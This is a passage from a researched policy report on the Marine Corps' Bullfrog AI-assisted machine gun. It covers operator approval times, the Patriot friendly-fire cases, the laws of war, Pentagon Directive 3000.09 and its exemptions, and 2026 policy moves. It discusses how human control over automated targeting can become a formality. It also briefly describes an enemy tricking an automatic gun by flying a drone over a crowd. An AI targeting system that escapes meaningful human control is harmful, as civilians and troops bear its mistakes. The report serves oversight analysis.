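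TechSpot's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Having an operator press the button could prevent many mistakes if the operator has enough time, understands the software's weaknesses and has other evidence about the target, but very few without these conditions. The bill that Axios described addresses the need for other evidence by requiring commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source.

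### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's computers classify objects from their radar tracks and recommend what to shoot, and in automatic mode they can also launch the missiles. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The next day an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy system and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

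In the Tornado case, the computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery detected no identification signal from the aircraft. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They followed their rules for self-defence, but had trained on generic threats rather than on false alarms. They also lacked their full communications equipment, so they had limited information about other aircraft in the area. A human made the decision, but had to catch the system's mistake using information that came almost entirely from that system.

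The Navy pilot died after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as they were ready. That setting had removed the approval step, so it matters whether a crew can change Bullfrog's mode and whether the screen clearly shows which mode is on.

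The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main phase of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even a low error rate was therefore dangerous, as it would be for Bullfrog wherever birds or friendly drones greatly outnumber hostile ones.

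The comparison has limits, because a Patriot crew sees symbols on a display and fires at objects many kilometres away, whereas Bullfrog uses cameras and engages within 800 metres. Bullfrog's operator can see that an object the software has labelled a drone is a bird if the picture is clear, but may have to depend on the label when the object is only two pixels wide.

### Two seconds for each drone

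Time limits how much an operator can check. A drone flying straight at the gun at 50 metres per second, or 180 km/h, is moving at roughly a Shahed's cruising speed. The time available inside Bullfrog's maximum effective range is

- for one drone: 800 m ÷ 50 m/s = 16 seconds
- for seven arriving together: 16 s ÷ 7 ≈ 2.3 seconds each

If the gun takes half a second to swing to the next drone and fires for 0.4 seconds, the operator would have about 1.4 of those 2.3 seconds to decide. A bullet takes another 1.7 seconds to reach a drone at maximum range, so a crew that waited to see whether a distant drone fell would have no time left. An operator could therefore do little more than approve each target as it appeared.

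But the crew could make most of the decision earlier. At 50 metres per second, a drone that L-MADIS detects 3,000 metres away takes 44 seconds to come within the gun's range. In that time, the crew could decide that the whole group is hostile, then use the button mainly to control when to fire. They might get less warning of fibre-guided drones, which only the radar and cameras can detect.

Automation can also give the operator more time to study the target. A gunner aiming by hand spends much of the 16 seconds following the drone and judging how far ahead to shoot. Bullfrog does both tasks, but the time saved helps only if the screen shows something useful and the crew does not simply take on more targets.

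People on the ground rarely approach as quickly as drones. Someone running at 3 metres per second would take almost four and a half minutes to cover 800 metres, and a car at 15 metres per second would take 53 seconds. If seven people ran together, the operator would still have about 38 seconds for each. But an attacker with a rifle doesn't have to reach the vehicle. A bullet fired from 300 metres away arrives in about half a second, and Marines under fire may have to shoot back at once.

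In those cases the urgency comes from what a person is doing. Software that labels someone a "person" doesn't establish whether that person is attacking, fleeing or carrying a tool. The need to shoot quickly at a swarm of drones is therefore a weak argument for giving software the same freedom against people. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns about this change of setting, contrasting the "constrained air-defense envelopes" in which militaries already use autonomous targeting with ground operations and cities, where AI is more likely to meet conditions outside its training. The report also accepts that autonomy has military value because AI can process information faster than people.

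### The September hearing on targeting speed

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of military AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were probably speaking at the hearing listed on the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The page is undated, but it covers the same subject, and the hearing documents include a newspaper article from late August 2026. The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings on human rights but does not write laws.

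Its five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In May, Feldstein (2026) had argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that AI-enabled warfare in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians. The commission's notice covers decision-support software and autonomous targeting tools, but neither the notice nor the titles of the documents submitted for the record mention Bullfrog.

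Much of the wider debate concerned systems that help commanders choose targets for missiles and aircraft. Just Security described a Pentagon official's sworn declaration about software that helped deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. That averages one target every three minutes, but each target may have been reviewed for longer, since many people could work at once and may have examined some targets in advance.

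The Pentagon's AI chief presented this speed as an advantage, telling the House Armed Services Committee in May that such tools "amplify human judgment" and had shortened the time needed to coordinate targeting (Stanley, 2026). The critics and the Pentagon disagree largely about how the saved time is used. If software finds a target in one minute instead of ten, staff can spend the other nine checking it or looking for more targets. Finding out which they do requires records of how long people spent on each target and how often they rejected the software's suggestion, not just the number of targets struck. The Marines could collect the same data in Bullfrog trials by logging every alert, the operator's response and the time it took.

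In 2026, people outside government proposed ways to make human approval more than a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the congressional armed services committees in June, asking for a law that would leave the decision with a human operator who had enough time and information to make it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argued for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm.

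### Distinction and precaution

The laws of war already limit when a Marine may fire any gun. The rule of distinction requires attackers to fire only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. They may not attack people who have surrendered or whose wounds prevent them from fighting. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in detail. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction as binding.

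Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and to reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Detecting a human shape is therefore only a small part of identifying a lawful human target. A soldier and a farmer can look alike to a camera, and a soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would endanger civilians because they would struggle to make such distinctions. That objection is strongest against a gun that selects people itself. With an approval step, the Marine must make the distinction and needs a screen that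 shows enough detail to do so.

At long range, Bullfrog's cameras may not show whether a person is carrying a rifle or a shovel. An ordinary camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view would show a person at 800 metres as about two pixels wide and eight tall. Tenfold magnification would make the person about 24 pixels wide and 81 tall, but a rifle 5 cm thick would still be only two or three pixels thick, much like a shovel handle. Marines who were unsure could keep watching, use another sensor or ask nearby troops. ACS has not published the resolution of Bullfrog's cameras, so the actual picture may be better or worse.

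These duties also apply when the target is a drone. Bullets that miss may land among civilians far beyond it. A crew near a town would have to consider the direction of fire, and might have to wait for the drone to move before shooting. It would help if Bullfrog can block fire in directions that the crew marks as unsafe, but the crew would still have to know where people are and update those directions as the buggy moves.

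The Pentagon's law of war manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people rather than weapons. The approval button does not by itself fulfil them. A commander who allowed Marines to use Bullfrog against people would have to ensure they could verify a target before firing and stop when circumstances changed.

### How Bullfrog differs from an ordinary machine gun

Much of the alarm about a gun that can fire at people applies equally to weapons Marines already have. They have used the M240 against people for decades, and remote weapon stations have let crews do so from inside armoured vehicles since the war in Iraq. A Marine at an ordinary M240 can fire without a computer or a second person approving the shot. Bullfrog adds software that can find a person, keep the gun on that person and present them as a target.

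More accurate fire could spare civilians. At 800 metres, a gunner who aims half a degree to one side misses by 7 metres. With the pointing accuracy that ACS claims, the miss would be about 23 cm, not counting the normal spread of the bullets. If Bullfrog came close to this against a ground target, it would put fewer bullets into nearby houses and might need shorter bursts. An operator behind cover can also wait to identify someone, whereas an exposed gunner may feel forced to shoot first.

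Accurate fire protects bystanders only when the operator has chosen the right target, and it makes a mistaken choice more deadly. Marines might also fire more often if difficult shots became easy. No published trial appears to have measured Bullfrog's accuracy or stray fire against ground targets, so the benefit to bystanders is plausible but untested.

L-MADIS further complicates the comparison with existing guns because its buggies probably had no mounted gun before Bullfrog. Bullfrog would give their crews a new way to fire at people as well as drones, and crews attacked on the ground would have an obvious reason to use it. The Marine Corps has not said publicly whether crews may fire at people, or whether its version of the software will let them select human targets.

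## Pentagon rules for weapons that select targets, 2012 to December 2026

No Pentagon rule bans outright a Bullfrog that selects and shoots people by itself, but the Marines would need permission from senior officials before developing one and again before fielding it. That requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though news reports have often said it does.

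### What the directive requires of every system

The Department of Defense's current rules, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so they apply to Bullfrog even if an operator approves every shot. The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government paper of 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ from one weapon to another, and even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense does not require anyone to control the gun by hand or approve each shot. A commander can exercise it beforehand, by deciding where, when and why to switch the weapon on. The rule is therefore weaker than it sounds, and much of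 the protection comes from more specific duties:

- **Testing.** The military must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator. Later changes to the software need tests of their own.
- **Controls.** The screen must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and how to turn functions on and off. This should make it harder to overlook an automatic mode, as a Patriot crew did in 2003.
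- **Training.** The services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and the tactics for using it. That is a good deal more than the half-hour qualification that ACS has described.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers must check the weapon against domestic law and the law of war when the military intends to buy or modify it.

The directive calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and states that this does not mean never firing.

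The Marines' prototype agreement with ACS is exempt from most procurement law but not from the testing rules, which apply to every type of contract the military uses. The directive binds the Pentagon, not the company, so ACS can build an autonomous version with its own money. Foreign buyers such as South Korea would follow their own rules once Washington had approved the sale.

### Senior review and the four exemptions

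Autonomous weapons usually also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

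"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use. The definition expressly includes prototype projects but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Marines could therefore try an autonomous Bullfrog on a range without approval to field it, but they would need that approval to take the same prototype on a deployment.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver covers only that review, so the weapon must still be tested and checked for legality. A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

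Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review altogether:

1. semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against certain attacks, and select only materiel targets
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, and select only materiel targets
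4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer can

A supervised gun on a Marine buggy qualifies for the second exemption only if it selects and engages "materiel targets for local defense" to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". On vehicles, ships and aircraft, the exemption covers "onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel". Materiel is the military's word for equipment and supplies, so it includes drones but not people. The 2012 version excluded people explicitly, allowing supervised weapons of this kind to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

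An exempt weapon still needs testing, legal review and ordinary approval from its service. Under the directive, the Pentagon's acquisition chief must also ensure that procurement rules require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. No such document for Bullfrog appears to be public. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

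### What changed in 2023

Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) gave the official reasons for the revision as new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, the additions included the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flow chart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group to advise officials who were unsure, but the revision set no major new limits on development.

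Two smaller changes affect guns like Bullfrog. The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons only when they defended crewed vehicles they were mounted on, or bases with people in them. The revision added "networked" defence, in which the weapon does not have to be on the vehicle it protects, and created the separate exemption for guns that guard unmanned vehicles. The pair of unmanned vehicles that carried a radar and a Bullfrog at the Army's Operation Jailbreak might qualify under the new exemption, but only if an operator was watching and could stop the gun.

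The revision also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definitions. This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### Three cases for Bullfrog

The Pentagon has not published a classification of Bullfrog. The answers in this table come from an analysis of the 2023 text, and officials who know the gun's software might answer differently.

| What the gun does | Category | Senior review needed? |
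|---|---|---|
| Fires at a drone after an operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No, if the gun has no autonomous mode |
| Selects and fires at drones while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not, when it defends a crewed vehicle or a base from attack |
| Selects and fires at a person | Autonomous | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |

The directive excludes unguided munitions, but this does not exempt Bullfrog in any of the three cases. An M240 bullet is unguided, but Bullfrog's cameras, software and motors form a weapon system that can select targets, which is what the directive governs. Reading the exclusion to cover the whole gun would also make the exemption for defensive weapons largely pointless, since defensive guns mostly fire unguided rounds.

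The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select a target. A Bullfrog fits this description if it shows the operator a drone and fires only after the operator presses a button.

The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft. If seven drones arrived together, the operator could select all seven at once and let the software choose the order and the moment to fire, and the gun would still count as semi-autonomous. An instruction to shoot any drone of a certain model would not qualify, because the directive excludes general classes of target.

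The condition about modes is harder to meet. ACS's strategy chief called the gun "fully autonomous-capable" in 2024. If the Marines' version includes a setting in which the gun is meant to select and engage targets on its own, it loses the semi-autonomous exemption even if crews never use that setting. The autonomous mode would then need its own exemption or a senior review. It is unclear from the text whether a function counts as a mode if ACS has locked it or left it out of the Marines' software.

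The second exemption probably applies when the gun targets drones under an operator's supervision, because a drone is materiel, an L-MADIS buggy has a crew on board, and an attack drone that crosses the gun's range in 16 seconds is a time-critical threat. The operator must also be able to stop the gun "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Bullets can't be recalled, so in practice the operator would have to step in before the gun fired.

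The exemption may not cover some of the work that Marines might want from L-MADIS. A small scout drone that circles and films is not obviously attacking. Marines on foot are neither a base nor a vehicle, so a gun that fired by itself to protect a patrol some distance from the buggy might also fall outside the exemption. Using L-MADIS on a ship's flight deck raises no such difficulty, because the ship has people on board. The Marines could ask the working group for advice on the borderline uses, or seek senior approval to be safe.

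A gun that selects its own targets could not be used against people without senior officials' approval, because none of the directive's exemptions would apply. The first covers only semi-autonomous weapons, and a gun that selects its own targets is not one. The second and third cover only materiel targets, and the fourth covers only non-lethal force. Adding a human supervisor would not exempt the gun. Senior officials could still approve it, because the directive sets out an approval procedure and does not ban such weapons.

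The Marines also could not avoid the review by fielding the gun for drones and later turning on a function for targeting people. Without specific approval, commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. As written, this rule would cover a software update that removed the approval step for human targets, but it works only if the people responsible for the gun know what the update does.

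The directive requires no senior review when Bullfrog finds a person and the operator presses the button to fire, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is not restricted to materiel. It thus relies on testing, training and the design of the screen to address critics' main worry, that an operator will approve whatever the software proposes. Restricting an exemption to materiel also protects people less than it might seem to, since a military truck is materiel even when it is full of soldiers.

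### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews to keep up with the technology.

The memorandum did not specify which parts of the directive should change, only that the update must follow a general policy. Under that policy, agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could mean a shorter review or wider exemptions. But they must also test their AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A gun that fires by itself under supervision could meet that definition as well as one that needs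 approval to fire.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If the Marines apply this to Bullfrog, ACS could not quietly remove the software's approval step in an update, though the government could still ask it to.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions, requesting answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. His most unusual argument was that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target so that the host country would expel American forces.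 An enemy could try a simple form of this against a Bullfrog in automatic mode by flying a drone low over a crowd between the gun and the horizon.

As of 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there appeared to be no public record of the update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the directive without announcing it, since it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change but need not tell the public. The January 2023 text remains the latest public version.

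Until 2029 the Pentagon must report to Congress's defence committees every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Congress may learn more than the public does. The report should include the Bullfrog if it selects its own targets, but probably not if it waits for someone to press a button.

### Proposals for new definitions

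While the Pentagon was meant to be rewriting the directive, outside analysts argued over its definitions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposed in *Defining Autonomy* that the military treat the software "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) as a weapon system in its own right.

This could matter for L-MADIS. A radar on one buggy might find an object, the command software might label it hostile, and Bullfrog on the other buggy might then present it to an operator, whose choice software outside the gun has already narrowed. Officials who examined Bullfrog alone could miss an error that began in the command software. Reviewing the whole chain would catch more of these errors, but it would mean more work each time the Marines replaced a sensor, and they were looking for a new radar and new cameras. The change might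 be smaller than it sounds, because the Pentagon's dictionary already defines a weapon system to include the weapon's related equipment.

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in the online journal Just Security, Tan (2026) saw the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, but argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

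For Bullfrog, the phrase "selected by an operator" most needs an update. Under the 2023 text, a Marine who studies a drone for ten seconds and one who presses the button by reflex have both selected a target. A revised definition could require that the operator have enough time and information to decide, a condition Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed to Congress in June. This would address much of the criticism of the approval button without forbidding the gun, but the Pentagon would have to decide how much time is enough when drones arrive in a group.

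The Senate Armed Services Committee took up some of these issues in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would write the existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. The draft would also require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. A central database would record failures and near misses.

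But the draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. For realistic testing, the draft relied on an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee's draft would be binding only if Congress passed it and the president signed it.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

In a memo dated 28 September and released on 2 October, Hegseth told officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster and to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. He wrote that self-imposed restrictions would not delay protection against drones. In a corrected version dated 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF 401, according to Vincent (2026)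 in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a department release republished by Newsroom America, sets out the new deadlines and procedures:

- If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office.
- Lawyers should generally finish a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
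- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials may grant temporary or conditional approval when tests show that the risk is low or manageable.

The memo's title refers to protecting American airspace, and much of it concerns bases at home, but the reviews it speeds up apply across the department. The Marines might be able to reuse some of the Army's safety work on Bullfrog, though not all of it, because the gun's configuration on a light buggy differs from that on a Bradley. Switching on an autonomous mode would be an even clearer material change.

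Neither the release nor Vincent's two reports mention Directive 3000.09, and the release states that the memo does not change existing policy on how troops use counter-drone systems. The senior review for a gun that selected human targets therefore seems to remain in force. If a Bullfrog needs only ordinary approval, officials are under pressure to grant it. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use, and one who delays for a month may have to answer to Hegseth's office. That pressure may be reasonable for a jammer that has already passed its tests, but it is riskier for a new gun with no published hit rate or false-alarm data, because a reviewer who needs more data has to ask for a delay.

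Ten days may be enough for a legal review to conclude that a machine gun aimed at drones is lawful. The lawyer would also need to know whether the software can select people, and whether anyone plans to use that function. The ten days start only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so a careful reviewer could still insist on answers to both questions.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Responsibility for some of these approvals could also move to a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September with "service-like authorities", and it would both buy and use unmanned systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under the 2023 directive, the civilian heads of the military departments are responsible for testing a weapon, reviewing its legality and submitting it for senior review. So is the head of Special Operations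 Command, which has its own power to buy equipment. A new command with similar powers might take on the same duties for the weapons it bought, and would then be checking equipment that it also had orders to field quickly.

Little of this is likely to affect Bullfrog on L-MADIS soon. The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027, and its planners had until the end of 2026 to discuss its buying powers with Congress, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to the planners' memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The Marine Corps already runs the L-MADIS programme and has signed the agreement with ACS, so for now the approvals stay with the Marines and the Department of the Navy.

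### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with weapons like Bullfrog, and the latest attempt to start negotiating one failed in November 2026. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Halfway through the November review conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia then rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN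 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The Marines could field Bullfrog before then, and the main limits on its use would be the general laws of war and the Pentagon's own directive.
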